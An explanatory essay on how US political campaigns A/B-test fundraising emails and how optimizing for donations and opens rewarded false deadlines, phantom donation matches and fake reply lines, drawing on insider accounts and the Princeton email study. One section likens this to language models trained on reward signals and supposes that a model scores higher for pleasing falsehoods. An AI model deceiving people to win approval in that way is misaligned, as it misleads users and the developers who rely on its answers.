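# Political fundraising emails and what optimizing for response does to honesty

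## How campaign fundraising emails are written, tested and sent

US candidates, party committees and political action committees (PACs, which raise and spend money on elections) send fundraising emails to the people on their mailing lists. They mostly target small-dollar donors, who usually give online and in amounts under $200. In the third quarter of 2026, these donors gave $833 million through ActBlue, the main Democratic payment platform, according to ActBlue's *The Surge Before the Blue Wave* (2026), though not all of that came in response to email.

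Before a campaign sends a fundraising email to its whole list, it usually runs an A/B test. It sends different versions to randomly chosen groups, then sends the version that gets the best response to everyone else. The practice spread after Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, which tested nearly every email and raised about $500 million with them. During the same years, false deadlines, invented donation matches and guilt appeals became common in American inboxes. It is hard to tell how much testing contributed to this change, because cheap sending, consultants' pay and competition between campaigns also encourage these tactics. Whether optimizing for response encourages dishonesty also matters for AI language models, which developers train partly on how people react to their answers.

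### From draft to full send

*Email Testing* (Sutton, 2013) gives the fullest public account of the procedure, based on a post-election interview with Toby Fallsgraff, the Obama campaign's email director. About 20 writers produced drafts almost constantly. For each send, the team chose four to six drafts and wrote three subject lines for each. It then adjusted the copy for four segments of the list: people who had already given that cycle, those among them who had saved their card details and could give with one click, people who had given in 2008 but not since, and people who had never given. A random sample of each segment received the competing messages. The team then tested the winning message's three subject lines and sent the message with the best one to the rest of the segment. The team repeated the process the next day.

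Each version goes to a randomly chosen group, so a large gap in donations must come from the email and not from the readers. The groups also have to be big. According to Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails*, the Obama team tested emails on 15% to 20% of a list of about 15 million people, typically using four messages with three subject lines each. An even split would have sent each of the 12 combinations to about 190,000 to 250,000 people.

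Few senders have lists like that, but software has made the method available to small ones too. Action Network's *What is email testing?*, a help page from a nonprofit whose online tools progressive groups use, gives the example of a list of 100,000. The sender emails the test versions to 10,000 people, waits "an hour or two", and sends the winner to the other 90,000. For lists under 10,000, the page advises splitting the whole list in half and applying the lesson to later emails, so testing shapes a sender's style over months but doesn't improve the email being tested.

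Software can choose the winning version automatically. In Action Network's *Automatic A/B Testing for your emails*, the user picks one "key statistic" and a number of hours, and the software then sends out the version with the highest figure without anyone having to look at it again. Raisemore's *How to perform email campaign A/B testing*, which describes a rival tool, calls for waiting at least one hour to collect opens. Senders can also test text messages. Malinsky's *Manually Select Winner for A/B Tests* explains how to try up to four versions of a text and choose one by click rate or revenue.

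Mummalaneni, Wang and Isaac (2024), in *Email Campaigns That Suit the Candidate*, interviewed three people who had run digital outreach for presidential campaigns. All three described sending nearly identical emails to the whole list, changing little more than the name and the suggested amount. One recalled that the Obama team briefly tried different topics for different readers and saw donations drop. So a winning email generally goes to everybody, including readers on whom it works badly.

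### What the test counts

The response metric is the measured behavior that a campaign uses to pick a winner. Action Network lists three ratios: the share of recipients who open the email, the share of openers who click a link, and the share of clickers who then take the action the email asks for. When the action is a donation, these ratios and the average gift multiply into dollars per recipient:

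dollars per recipient = (opens ÷ recipients) × (clicks ÷ opens) × (gifts ÷ clicks) × average gift

Suppose a campaign sends one version of an email to 10,000 people. If 20% open it, 5% of the openers click, and a fifth of the clickers give $25 each, the version brings in 20 gifts and $500, or 5 cents per recipient. A rival version that drew 24 such gifts would raise 6 cents per recipient, or $10,000 more over another million recipients. But a gap of four gifts could easily be luck. Opens and clicks arrive sooner and in larger numbers, so a sender with a modest list may be tempted to judge versions by them instead. An open is also the response least like a considered gift, because a subject line can prompt it before the reader has seen any of the argument.

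When a sender repeatedly picks the emails that score best on any metric, traits that raise that metric become more common, whether or not anyone intends it.

None of these numbers depends on whether the email is true. A $25 donation prompted by an imaginary match counts the same as one prompted by a real match. Donors who regret giving mostly do so after the winning version has gone out, too late to affect the test. In October 2015, Mark English, a supporter of Senator Rand Paul, received an email with the subject line "Fw: Please reach out to Mark". It contained what looked like a note from Paul asking an aide to check on English. He called it "a little dishonest" in an NPR story, Michigan Public's *'Bill Wants To Meet You'* (2015), but a tally of opens would have counted him as a success.

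Unsubscribes are the only common measure that detects annoyance, and they miss everyone who stays subscribed but stops reading. Fallsgraff told NPR that his team watched them, and Action Network offers a "circuit breaker" that holds back a winning email if too many test readers leave the list. According to MediaPost's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual Testing*, even the Obama campaign had little evidence that it was not alienating supporters beyond the fact that money kept coming in. Luidhart, a consultant quoted in HuffPost's *This Is How Campaigns Get You To Open Their Emails*, advised campaigns to slow down a little if unsubscribes rose, but otherwise to "just abuse" the list.

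Harm to other senders is even harder to see. In *Panic! Everything's bad! Give me money!!*, Ben Samuels, who ran for Congress in 2022, calls the result a tragedy of the commons, because each campaign gains by sending more email while all of them draw on the same donors' patience. He does not measure the loss, and one campaign's A/B test could not do so, since every group in the test also receives other campaigns' email. Tactical Tech's *A/B Testing* points out that voters are generally unaware that they are in such tests and that campaigns often run them without independent ethical oversight.

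### Lists, consultants and payment platforms

A campaign needs addresses before it can test anything. It may not copy them from the public record of donations, because the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, bars using donors' names from its reports to solicit money. Campaigns therefore build their own lists or pay for someone else's.

Building an email list often starts with a Facebook ad that leads to a sign-up form, which may look like a survey or petition. After the Mueller investigation into Russian election interference, for instance, Democrats used online "polls" about releasing the report to collect contact details, according to The Daily Beast's *Dems Find Political Silver Lining in Russia Collusion Dud*. Several campaigns can also share one petition. Roll Call's *Your email address could be worth $8 to a political campaign* (2019) describes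 a Medicare for All petition that Representative Linda Sanchez sent to supporters and that 16 other candidates and organizations had helped pay for. When a sponsor's subscriber signs a shared petition, that sponsor gets a new name from another sponsor's list in return. As a result, people can get emails from candidates in states they have never visited.

Campaigns also rent names, or swap them for names of equal value, such as recent donors for recent donors. Roll Call reported in 2019 that renting a name typically cost $2 to $3, but could cost as little as 40 cents on a big national list or as much as $8 on a small local one. Partisan news sites rent out their readers' names too. Axios' *Web/fundraising email loop* (2021) described a case in which subscribers to Big League Politics got an email from the site and then, within the hour, a donation request from Representative Marjorie Taylor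 Greene on the same theme. Outright purchases are rarer, but the Democratic National Committee paid $6.5 million for Kamala Harris's list in late 2025, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *Kamala Harris Sold Her Email List to DNC* (2026). The sale suggests that a list keeps some value after election day, contrary to what Luidhart's advice implied.

Renting an email list can pay off even when the vendor takes most of the money raised, because people who respond join the candidate's own list, and past donors are much more likely to give again. Greene and Senator Josh Hawley each reported raising more than $3 million in the first quarter of 2021 and each spent almost $600,000 on list rental, according to ProPublica's *How Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene Juiced Their Fundraising Numbers*. Their top vendor charges as much as 80% of what an email raises, according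 to a contract in court records.

Most campaigns hire an outside firm to write and send the emails, Samuels reports, and the firm justifies its fees by the money it brings in. Those fees can be a large part of the total. Jordan Wood's 2025 Senate campaign in Maine raised nearly $4 million and paid more than $2 million to one digital firm, the political scientist Adam Bonica found in an August 2026 investigation for the newsletter data4democracy. Bonica's earlier data4democracy investigation, *The Mothership Vortex* (2025), estimated that a network of PACs around the consulting firm Mothership Strategies had raised about $678 million from individuals since 2018 and paid Mothership $159 million of it. A firm in this position earns from this month's receipts, while much of the harm from wearing out donors falls on the party. Some firms do seem to feel that harm too. In Campaigns & Elections'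 *Election Briefing* (2026), a Democratic fundraiser recommended moving away from "sugar-rush programs" and a Republican one spoke of maintaining a relationship with donors.

Payment platforms process donations and pass them on to campaigns. ActBlue, founded in 2004, is legally a conduit that forwards each contribution for a flat 3.95% fee, according to the FEC's *MUR 8132 (ActBlue, et al.) Factual and Legal Analysis*. Republicans launched WinRed in 2019 to compete with it. WinRed, a for-profit business, handled $1.8 billion from 4.5 million small-dollar donors during the 2024 campaign, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). HuffPost reported that WinRed's fee at launch was 3.8% plus 30 cents, which comes to 68 cents on a $10 gift, compared with about 40 cents at ActBlue. Both platforms earn more when donors give more, regardless of what prompted the gift.

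### Deceptive claims and pressure tactics

A deceptive claim is a statement or format that gives the reader a false belief. A pressure tactic works through guilt, fear, urgency or curiosity and need not state anything false. The table shows the main tactics, with lines from real emails.

| Tactic | Example | Which side of the line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| False deadline | "the deadline is just hours away" | Deceptive if nothing changes at that hour | data4democracy |
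| False matching claim | "Quadruple-match EXPIRES in 180 MINUTES!" | Deceptive if no other donor multiplies the gift | data4democracy |
| Guilt appeal | "We're BEGGING." | Pressure | data4democracy |
| Fake reply line | "Fw: Please reach out to Mark" | Deceptive if nobody forwarded anything | Michigan Public |
| Alarm | "All hope is lost." | Pressure, until it misstates a fact | data4democracy |

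Readers often can't tell from the wording alone whether an email is honest. Hawley's 2021 emails pressed donors with a "critical deadline on March 31", which was in fact the last day of that quarter's FEC reporting period. Promises that another donor will match a gift are harder to check, because readers can't see the supposed second donor. Samuels, a former candidate, thinks the odds are "extremely high" that any given match is a lie, though that estimate isn't based on a count. Axios' *Party platforms pressed over deceptive fundraising* (2021) reported that both parties had used phantom matches and donation forms with the recurring-gift box already ticked.

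Some lines combine emotional pressure with deception. Telling a reader that they are "the only Democrat in your city who hasn't responded" works through guilt, but it also makes a factual claim that is almost certainly false. People in the trade are more lenient. One insider told Jezebel that passing off a staff member's email as the politician's own is "probably not the worst thing to mislead someone about", and put exaggerated urgency "on the line". Under the definition used here, signing the politician's name to a staff member's email is also deceptive, though mildly so.

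### Reward signals in language models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to produce text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further with a reward signal, a number that scores its answers, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. To get that number, developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. They then train a second model to predict those choices, which lets them score far more answers than people could read. They can also use feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up ratings or return visits. Picking emails by response is similar, because campaigns measure how people react to competing versions and then use more of whatever raised the number. If people tend to prefer a pleasing falsehood, the model scores higher for telling it, just as a campaign raises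 more money from an invented donation match that donors believe, unless someone checks the claim and makes the score depend on the result.

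## What campaigns' own tests selected

Most of what outsiders know about campaigns' email tests comes from the staff and consultants who ran them. Obama's 2012 team has talked the most. Amelia Showalter, its director of digital analytics, said in Campaigns & Elections' *On the Hill* that the team tested "any sort of messaging, any gimmicks", and that anything supporters saw more than once had done well in a test. The team often thought of a test in the morning, ran it in the afternoon and had results by evening. MediaPost reported that on October 17, 2012, the team emailed 166 segments of its list, and that 84 of those mailings were A/B tests.

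### Informal and alarming winners in 2012

The best-known test took place in June 2012, when Obama's campaign tried a dozen subject lines on an email about how much more money his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney, was raising. Michelangelo D'Agostino, an analyst on the campaign, described the test in the Harvard Gazette's *Crunching data in the campaign cave*. From the results in small test groups, his model projected that "I will be outspent" would raise $2.5 million from the full list and "Thankful every day" only $545,000. The campaign used the first subject line, and the email raised $2.6 million.

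Accounts differ on how many versions competed. The Week's *Why President Obama's annoying campaign emails worked*, citing Bloomberg Businessweek, puts the number at 18, the winner plus the 17 it beat. The two counts may refer to different things, since the team usually wrote four to six drafts with three subject lines each, which makes 12 to 18 combinations.

The gap of about $2 million between the best and worst versions is partly a forecast, because only the winner went to the whole list. It also overstates what testing gained, since a team without tests would probably have sent something between the two. But that team might not have done much better than average. "We were so bad at predicting what would win," Showalter said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Uglier Campaign Fundraising Emails Make More Money*. Econsultancy put the gain from all the campaign's testing at about $200 million, but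 nobody can observe what the team would have raised without testing.

The winners were mostly informal or alarming. "Hey" was the most reliable subject line of the campaign, and D'Agostino said it "just kept on winning". Mild swearing and ugly formatting, such as giant links and yellow highlighting, also did well. In the June test, "I will be outspent" and "Some scary numbers" beat the hopeful "Change". None of these lines is an outright lie. "I will be outspent" was a forecast that proved only partly right. Obama's campaign committee far outspent Romney's, but outside groups' heavy spending for Romney left the two sides roughly level.

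At least one winning version did mislead people a little. The donation page originally invited donors to save their payment details to make the next gift quicker. When the team changed this to "Now save your payment information", the share who did so rose by 20–30%. According to Econsultancy, donors thought this was the next step and didn't realize it was optional. The new wording misled them without stating anything false, and donors who saved their details because of the misunderstanding counted as successes in the test. Saved details made one-click giving possible, which Fallsgraff called the fundraising "game changer" of 2012.

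Managers limited what could enter the tests. Rospars (2014), who oversaw online fundraising for both Obama campaigns, says in *Obama Digital Guru to Democrats* that the staff put their experiments through a "creative filter" that reflected the kind of organization they wanted to be. He is defending his own work, but a Romney campaign official similarly told Bangor Daily News (2012) that the campaign was consciously taking a lower-key approach.

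The Obama team also concluded that it could send far more email than seemed polite. In *The science behind those Obama emails*, Pack quotes Fallsgraff as saying that the data showed no "negative consequences to sending more", though Fallsgraff conceded that the volume at least mildly irritated some people. *Annoying Emails Work Way Better Than You'd Think* (2013) suggests that setting aside the wish not to annoy people may have been the campaign's "single greatest conceptual breakthrough". The evidence for this seems thin. In MediaPost's *Did The Obama Campaign Send Too Much Email?*, Fallsgraff credits testing, but his main evidence is again that donations continued.

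### Doom at the House Democrats' committee

The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's arm for House elections, used deadlines and matches before Obama's team explained its methods. ProPublica's *Wake up* (2012) preserves a DCCC email of May 31, 2012, that announced a "Midnight Match Deadline" and promised to match gifts 2-to-1. The deadline was a real FEC reporting date, but the email named no matching donor. ProPublica found only one version among 32 recipients, which gives no sign of a test, but a test on a small part of the list could easily have missed them all.

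By early 2014 the committee's subject lines had become ominous. Daily Kos' *Re Ominous Subject Lines* lists 23 that one subscriber received in about a month. Thirteen contained the word "loss" or "defeat", and all 13 arrived before Democrats lost the Florida special election. Someone who saw "humiliating loss" could reasonably think the party had just lost something, so lines like this went beyond pressure and came close to deception. In May the committee sent "All hope is lost". TIME reported that it had already raised more online than in the whole 2012 election cycle.

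In The Washington Post's *From shaming to semi-stalking, Democrats flood inboxes for last-minute campaign cash* (2014), the committee's digital director, Brandon English, said it knew what would work from "lots and lots and lots and lots and lots of testing." But his 12-member team conceived, wrote, edited and sent most emails within an hour, usually in response to the news. That left little time to test each one, since competing versions need about an hour just to collect opens. More likely, the team learned from past results which kinds of email raised money and wrote more of them. English also described comparing a mailing's donations with those from earlier ones, which is weaker than an A/B test because the news changes between mailings. For example, a series of emails about a possible impeachment of Obama raised a record $2.1 million in July 2014, but the threat itself may have moved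 donors as much as the wording did.

The committee's leaders defended the approach in public. Steve Israel, the congressman who chaired the committee through the 2014 election, argued that telling supporters there was nothing to worry about would not raise the money needed to win, HuffPost (2015) reported. Kelly Ward, the executive director, told The Washington Post that supporters' outrage at the Republican Congress was "very real". Neither gave figures comparing alarming emails with calmer ones. A progressive activist told HuffPost that the committee had certainly made a lot of money, but that nobody knew whether more engaging emails would have raised even more.

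Some Democrats worried that constant talk of defeat would keep supporters from voting. Moulitsas recalls in *No, the sky isn't falling* that DCCC staff swore they had tested for this and found no loss of enthusiasm. A spokesman also gave HuffPost data showing that most people on the list were habitual voters, but that doesn't show whether the emails made them more or less eager to vote.

The committee also used plainly deceptive tactics. TIME reported in September 2014 that both the DCCC and its Republican counterpart were promising to "triple-match" donations. Experts called this an outright lie, and neither committee would comment. An allied group, House Majority PAC, labeled emails as coming from staff members' "(personal)" accounts. The next year, The Nation's *Why Are Political Groups Pretending to Be Debt Collectors?* described DCCC emails that looked like final notices from a collection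 agency. The Center for Public Integrity found that between January 2017 and early 2018, the committee sent more than two dozen messages falsely promising that it was not asking for money. One led to a survey that ended with a request for $3 or more.

It isn't clear that tests selected any of these. "They must think it works if they keep doing it," a former Republican press secretary told the Center for Public Integrity. But a committee could also keep using a bad line because almost any email raised something. Kristin Oblander, a fundraising consultant for Democrats, said this steady income gave the DCCC room to experiment with subject lines. An NBC News passage in a DCCC press release describes a much clearer case of a test changing a decision. After the 2016 election, staff used early test results to persuade the committee's leaders to spend millions of dollars building the email list,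 though that decision was about how many people to reach, not what to tell them.

### Copying, hiring and the Trump campaign

Smaller campaigns copied the big senders. In ABC News' *‘Empty Beer Mugs’* (Good, 2014), the Democratic consultant Anne Lewis described people looking at Obama and saying, "I want what he's having." House and Senate campaigns typically had lists of 50,000 to 100,000 people, enough to test a couple of subject lines but not 20. Andrew Bleeker, a former Obama consultant, said that midterm campaigns tended to "borrow freely" from larger ones. Candidates therefore used lines that had won on Obama's list without properly testing them on their own lists, and those lines didn't necessarily suit them. An unknown House candidate may need an introduction, for example, while a president can write "hey" because everyone knows what the election is about.

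Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign could experiment more. In November 2015 alone, it used 50 subject lines to ask for money and promote contests to win dinner with one of the Clintons, according to data the email marketing firm Return Path gave NPR for a story carried by Michigan Public (2015).

Tactics also become less effective when other campaigns copy them. Lewis told ABC News that her firm's tests showed extreme subject lines becoming somewhat less effective once everyone used them. Obama's staff had noticed the same thing on a smaller scale when yellow highlighting stopped working after its novelty wore off. A sender whose usual lines are becoming less effective can tone them down, try something new or make them more extreme. Bleeker saw trends in campaign email "becoming more extreme".

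The DCCC's style also spread through hiring. In 2014 two of its senior digital staff, Greg Berlin and Charles Starnes, founded the consulting firm Mothership Strategies, according to data4democracy. Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, names Jake Lipsett as a third founder. Lipsett had also worked at the DCCC, and his biography at LittleSis' *Jake Lipsett* credits him with developing online tactics there that House campaigns across the country used. Mothership may well have run its own tests, but its founders could have brought the DCCC's style with them. Adriel Hampton, a consultant who dislikes the style, wrote in Campaigns & Elections' *From Fear Comes Loathing* that the staff at such agencies "invariably" came up through a party committee or a campaign it had backed.

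Mothership's first famous client was Jon Ossoff, who ran in a special election for a Georgia House seat in 2017. The New Republic reported that his campaign raised $23.6 million, with subject lines that often contradicted emails from earlier the same day. According to a Washington Post passage quoted in Election Law Blog, the firm's clients sent lines such as "Our bank account is ALMOST EMPTY!" during the 2018 midterms. Donors couldn't check that factual claim until the sender's next FEC report.

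Managers could also turn against the style. After the Post's January 2019 article, campaigns including Ossoff's began to drop Mothership, according to *Inside the rebirth of a controversial Democratic digital juggernaut*. The firm turned to working for little-known PACs, which paid it a large share of what they raised, and kept sending the same kind of email.

Donald Trump's 2020 campaign went further than any of these. Blue State, the agency Rospars founded, counted an average of 17 Trump emails a day in October, more than three times as many as Biden sent, and 27 on October 31. That month, 91% of the Trump campaign's fundraising appeals promised a match. The promised match grew from 200% earlier in the year to 1,000% just before the election. Blue State considered the matches almost certainly fake because federal law limits how much any one donor can give, so no donor could legally match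 thousands of gifts at these rates.

The reason the matches grew is less clear. Blue State attributes campaign emails like these to heavy testing, but it judged Trump's from the outside and showed no test results. Larger numbers may have won A/B tests. Or donors may have grown used to smaller ones, as Blue State suspected, and staff may then have raised the figure without testing. In Campaigns & Elections' *Are Email Fundraising Practitioners Ready for a Federal Crackdown?*, Parks Bennett, who runs the Republican firm Campaign Inbox, said a 1,000% match "is ridiculous, but it does work", though he gave no figures.

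### Defenders and critics in the trade

People who defend these emails usually start with the money they raise. The DCCC raised over $70 million online in 2014, nearly all of it through email, and its total fundraising exceeded its Republican counterpart's by over $40 million. Israel said that Democrats needed small donors because they lacked wealthy backers like the Koch brothers, according to HuffPost. In 2014 he apologized to reporters for the volume of email but insisted that "it works", according to The New Republic. Zac Moffatt, Romney's digital director in 2012, also defended the committee. He assumed that its staff were tracking how fast they wore out the list and how much money it brought in, while critics were relying on gut feeling.

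Other defenders make narrower points. Stephanie Grasmick Sager, a partner at a firm that had the DCCC as a client, told The New Republic that nobody worries about presidential campaigns "ruining TV" with nonstop ads in October. Berlin boasted of Mothership "out-netting anybody else", meaning its clients had more left after costs than they would have had with a rival. Some consultants say their donation matches are real. Juliana Dolcimascolo of Sapphire Strategies told Campaigns & Elections that her firm lines up a large donor before promising a match.

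Mike Nellis, who runs the Democratic fundraising firm Authentic, doubts that this is common. He had heard of only one campaign that made a serious effort to honor a match as donors would understand it. He also called the tactics of firms like Mothership "slash and burn" and said they made it harder for everybody to raise money online. Blue State calls Trump's approach "churn and burn": a campaign acquires names cheaply, bombards them for decent returns and loses most of them. It argues that a campaign can also use its email list to organize supporters, but gives that up when it treats them only as a source of cash.

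Kenneth Pennington, Bernie Sanders's former digital director, told The New Republic that most people who give by email are senior citizens, and that some find a "FINAL NOTICE" confusing and frightening. He said bad emails also hurt other senders, because people who tune them out start to ignore good ones too.

Critics can point to successful campaigns that did things differently. Sanders raised $218 million online with emails that often ran 1,000 words or more, although his campaign once had to correct misleading information about the ticket price for a Clinton fundraiser. He also had unusually enthusiastic supporters, so his total doesn't show what the same emails would raise for an ordinary House candidate. Hampton reports that a hopeful email program brought one candidate 195 online donations in July and 459 in November. But donations tend to rise before an election whatever the tone,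 and there was no comparison group.

Moulitsas objects that the DCCC was counting the wrong thing, because its job is to win elections and Republicans gained 13 House seats in 2014. Ossoff lost too, by nearly four points. Archie Parnell, a Democrat, lost by about the same margin in a similarly Republican South Carolina district after raising only $763,000. These results raise doubts about how much late money helps a campaign, but they don't show how well the emails raised it.

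There is some direct evidence that one sender's habits can cost others money. Leichtman, a Democratic technology strategist, says that on January 31, 2014, an email hit an address that anti-spam groups use to catch careless senders, and the company that delivered it landed on a widely used block list. For several hours, only half of the email from the DCCC, the Democratic National Committee and the company's other clients reached inboxes, though not all of these clients were necessarily at fault. The trouble came from poor list management, not from lies. Leichtman knew of no thorough test of such costs, so he proposed one across many organizations.

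Industry figures fit both sides' arguments. In 2014 nonprofits' response rates to fundraising emails fell by 11% while their online revenue grew by 14%, according to a benchmark report that HuffPost cites, so sending more emails still paid. Leichtman predicted that the big programs' success "can't possibly last forever". Yet *The Democrats Won't Stop Spamming* (Shaw, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the party's Senate committee was still warning of a "last chance" to update a membership before midnight.

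### How far to trust these accounts

Obama's staff refused to discuss their emails until after they had won, according to a Businessweek passage quoted by Gruber (2012). Had Obama lost, the same tests might have attracted little interest or been cited as an example of what went wrong. The people who discussed the tests often had something to sell, too. Showalter relaunched her consulting business after the election and hoped to bring this kind of testing to other progressive groups. The critics also have a commercial interest, since Nellis, Blue State and Hampton all sell services that compete with the style they condemn.

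Insiders are most believable on what they did and saw, such as which subject lines they tried, what they counted and which version won. They also deserve some trust when they admit something inconvenient. Showalter revealed that the staff couldn't predict winners, and Bennett conceded that exaggerated matches might hurt the whole industry in the long run. Both had little to gain by saying so. Insiders' claims about long-term effects are weaker, because they rarely had a comparison group of supporters who went without the emails for months.

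Even the best-documented test doesn't show why the winning email did better. "I will be outspent" and "Thankful every day" differ in subject and mood, and only one of them gives the reader a reason to donate. To learn whether dishonesty raises more money, a campaign would have to test a false claim against an honest version of the same appeal, such as an invented donation match against a plain request for the same cause. None of these insiders describes such a test. The closest example in their accounts is the Obama campaign's payment prompt, where changing a few words led more donors to mistake an option for a required step.

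## What large collections of emails show

Anyone can join a campaign's mailing list and save the emails, though outsiders can't see the campaign's test results. Researchers who join thousands of lists can count how often senders use misleading or pressuring lines, without relying on what campaign staff remember or choose to reveal.

### The Princeton study

The main study of this kind, from Princeton University, is *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023). Mathur, Wang and colleagues collected 317,366 emails from the 2020 election cycle, sent by more than 3,000 campaigns and organizations, including PACs and candidates for federal and state office.

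The team built a bot to sign up for the lists and set up a mail server to store the emails the campaigns sent. The bot ran on OpenWPM, software that automates web browsing across large numbers of sites and that privacy researchers use to study online tracking. Collection began in December 2019. The archive held a little over 100,000 emails by June 2020 and more than 280,000 when The Cyber Post wrote about it later that year, so most of the emails date from the second half of 2020.

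The researchers measured six tactics that push people to open an email. Three deceive readers through the way an inbox displays a message: a "Re:" or "Fwd:" on an email that is neither a reply nor a forward, a sender field formatted to look like a conversation the reader has already joined, and a sender name that hides which organization is writing. The researchers call these dark patterns, a common term for interface designs that trick people. The other three resemble clickbait and are mostly pressure tactics: withholding information to make readers curious, sensational wording, and urgency.

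The median active sender used the deceptive formats in 5% of its emails and the clickbait-like tactics in 37%. But the worst senders could use these tactics far more often without changing the median. If five campaigns use deceptive formats in 0%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60% of their emails, the median is 5% but the average is about 17%. A median also gives a campaign that sent 30 emails the same weight as Trump's, which sent more than 2,000, so the mix of emails a subscriber sees depends heavily on which campaigns write most often.

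The 5% figure is probably more reliable than the 37%. An address used only to fill in sign-up forms has no earlier conversations, so any "Re:" or imitation thread sent to it is fake, and software can find it by searching for a few characters. Identifying a hidden sender takes a little more work, because someone has to compare the displayed name with the organization behind the email. But deciding whether a subject line is sensational or withholds information takes judgment, and a stricter definition would lower the 37%.

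However, the study's figures, including the 5%, are best read as a minimum for deception. The six tactics cover only what readers see before they open an email, while many false deadlines and invented matches appear in the text. A subject line can also mislead without imitating a reply. Michigan Public reported that in December 2015 Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign sent a plea for money with the subject line "Dropping out". Cruz stayed in the race until the following May. Anyone who read only that line could have wrongly believed he was quitting, yet it looks more like clickbait than like any of the three deceptive formats.

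In a 2020 working paper, an earlier version of the study based on roughly the first 100,000 emails, Mathur and colleagues found that 99% of senders occasionally used at least one of the six tactics. The median sender used one in about 43% of its emails. They also found that 322 organizations had shared the team's email address with others. Only 77 of these, about a quarter, disclosed the sharing in a privacy policy, and 133 had no policy at all.

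### Spotting tests from the outside

A single inbox can't reveal an A/B test, because each subscriber normally gets only one version. The Princeton team therefore collected emails from different locations in the US. Two addresses on the same list should usually receive the same email at about the same time. If the text matches but the subject lines differ, the sender has probably split its list to test both. Some differences could instead reflect targeting, such as a Senate campaign writing differently to people in its own state, but that explanation is weak when the differences don't follow geography.

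Mathur and colleagues concluded from these comparisons that senders refine the manipulative tactics through A/B testing. This is useful support for the insiders' accounts because the researchers were not selling consulting services.

The method will also miss many tests. If a sender with a list of 100,000, the size in Action Network's example, tries two versions on 5,000 people each and then sends the winner to the rest, each inbox has a 5% chance of getting the losing version. An observer can notice the test only if one inbox gets the loser and another gets the winner, which happens about 9.5% of the time with two inboxes and about 14% with three. A sender that splits its whole list in half is much easier to catch, since two inboxes will get different versions half the time. Outside counts therefore understate how much testing goes on, and probably miss tests on big lists most often.

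An observer who spots two versions of an email still can't tell what the sender measured, which version won, or whether the winner was more misleading than the loser. If a campaign tested one fake "Re:" line against another, the email would be deceptive whichever won, so the test wouldn't make deception more common. Writers could also have copied the tactics from other campaigns and only then started testing variations. So the study shows that tested emails often contain manipulative tactics, but it doesn't show that testing caused this.

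The Nation argued that the growing volume of email had greatly expanded the industry's culture of "optimization". If so, campaigns may have turned to both testing and louder subject lines because readers had stopped noticing ordinary ones.

Researchers could test the idea better with the Princeton emails, which the team offers to journalists and academics. The winning subject line in a test goes out last, so with enough inboxes a researcher could identify the winners by timing and check whether the winners were more deceptive than the losers. Researchers could also compare senders that test heavily with similar senders that don't, but the results would be harder to interpret, because large campaigns are likely to both test more and have more aggressive consultants.

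Bots also receive an unusual selection of email. Campaigns often write differently to people who have already given, as Obama's team did in 2012, and bots miss these emails because they don't donate. The tactics campaigns use on their most reliable donors could be better or worse than the ones in the archive. This is a serious gap because critics worry most about older donors who give repeatedly.

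### Change from one election to the next

The Princeton study covers a single election cycle, so it can't show whether deception was becoming more common. Comparing its two versions doesn't show this either, because the working paper's 43% counts emails with any of the six tactics, while the published paper reports the deceptive and clickbait-like tactics separately.

No published study seems to have counted the same tactics in the same way over several elections. Chen, Borah and colleagues (2024), in *Battle for Inbox and Bucks*, called for research on how email strategies had evolved over multiple elections, which suggests they hadn't found such a study either. The evidence comes from separate collections that people built for different purposes.

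For the 2012 cycle, ProPublica gathered emails from readers and compared the versions they had received. For 2016, the political scientists Ben Epstein and Jeff Broxmeyer studied ten months of presidential campaign emails, according to *2016 presidential campaign emails reveal strategy, surprises* (2020), a summary from the University of Toledo. They examined how often campaigns wrote and what they asked for, but not whether the emails were honest. For the 2020 cycle, The Markup (2020) collected 5,134 emails to study how Gmail sorted them. It used a different address for each sender so it could trace every email to a sign-up, and gave a Tampa zip code when a form required one. For 2024 and 2026, there are striking examples but no comparable counts.

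Even simple totals are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues found 2,248 Trump emails in an archive covering more than 18 months around the 2020 election. They cite an earlier count of 2,558 unique emails from the 484 days before the election. The longer period has the smaller total, so either one collection missed emails or the emails were counted differently.

The clearest change is in volume. Epstein and Broxmeyer found that Hillary Clinton's campaign sent supporters eight emails a week at its peak in 2016. In 2020, Biden's campaign usually sent 15 to 30 a week and reached about 50 around election day, while Trump's reached about 110, according to Chen and colleagues. The difference between the two Democrats is too large to dismiss, but it isn't exact, because Clinton's campaign stopped writing to people who had shown no interest since signing up. It did this in August, when most campaigns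 would send more, and an address that only collected emails would have missed any sent after that. Return Path also found that her campaign used 50 subject lines in November 2015, which suggests that no single inbox received every email, since eight a week comes to only about 35 a month.

Trump's own emails changed even more. In 2016 his campaign was "oddly silent" by email until October, Broxmeyer said, and then asked less often for money and more often for people to attend events or make phone calls. In 2020, 95% of Trump's and Biden's emails contained a fundraising word such as "donate" or "war chest". That figure may be a little high, because a keyword search can pick up standard footer text. Chen and colleagues note that the Princeton team removed footers and found a donation request in 70% of a sample of emails, though that sample covered many more senders.

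It is harder to say whether the tone became more extreme. Bleeker, the former Obama consultant, thought so in 2014, but the same article, carried by Good Morning America, reported that campaigns' conversational approach "remains the same" as in 2012. WVTF (2016), a public radio station in Virginia, found that some emails from the Clinton and Trump sides "aren't that different from Obama's". One of its examples was a Clinton email headed "[insert name here] vs. Donald Trump".

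More recent reports are also mixed. Experts in small-dollar fundraising told The Washington Post in June 2024 that Trump's emails were aggressive even by his standards, according to Political Wire's *Trump Amps Up Lies In Fundraising Emails* (2024). People close to Trump said the emails were part of a deliberate strategy that had helped him erase Biden's financial lead. But some of the subject lines quoted in MPR News' *‘Action required,’ ‘Leadership chose, YOU’* (2026), such as "We really need your help", are milder than the "All hope is lost" that House Democrats sent in 2014. Reporters also tend to quote the strangest emails, so articles from different years are weak evidence of what the average email was like in each year.

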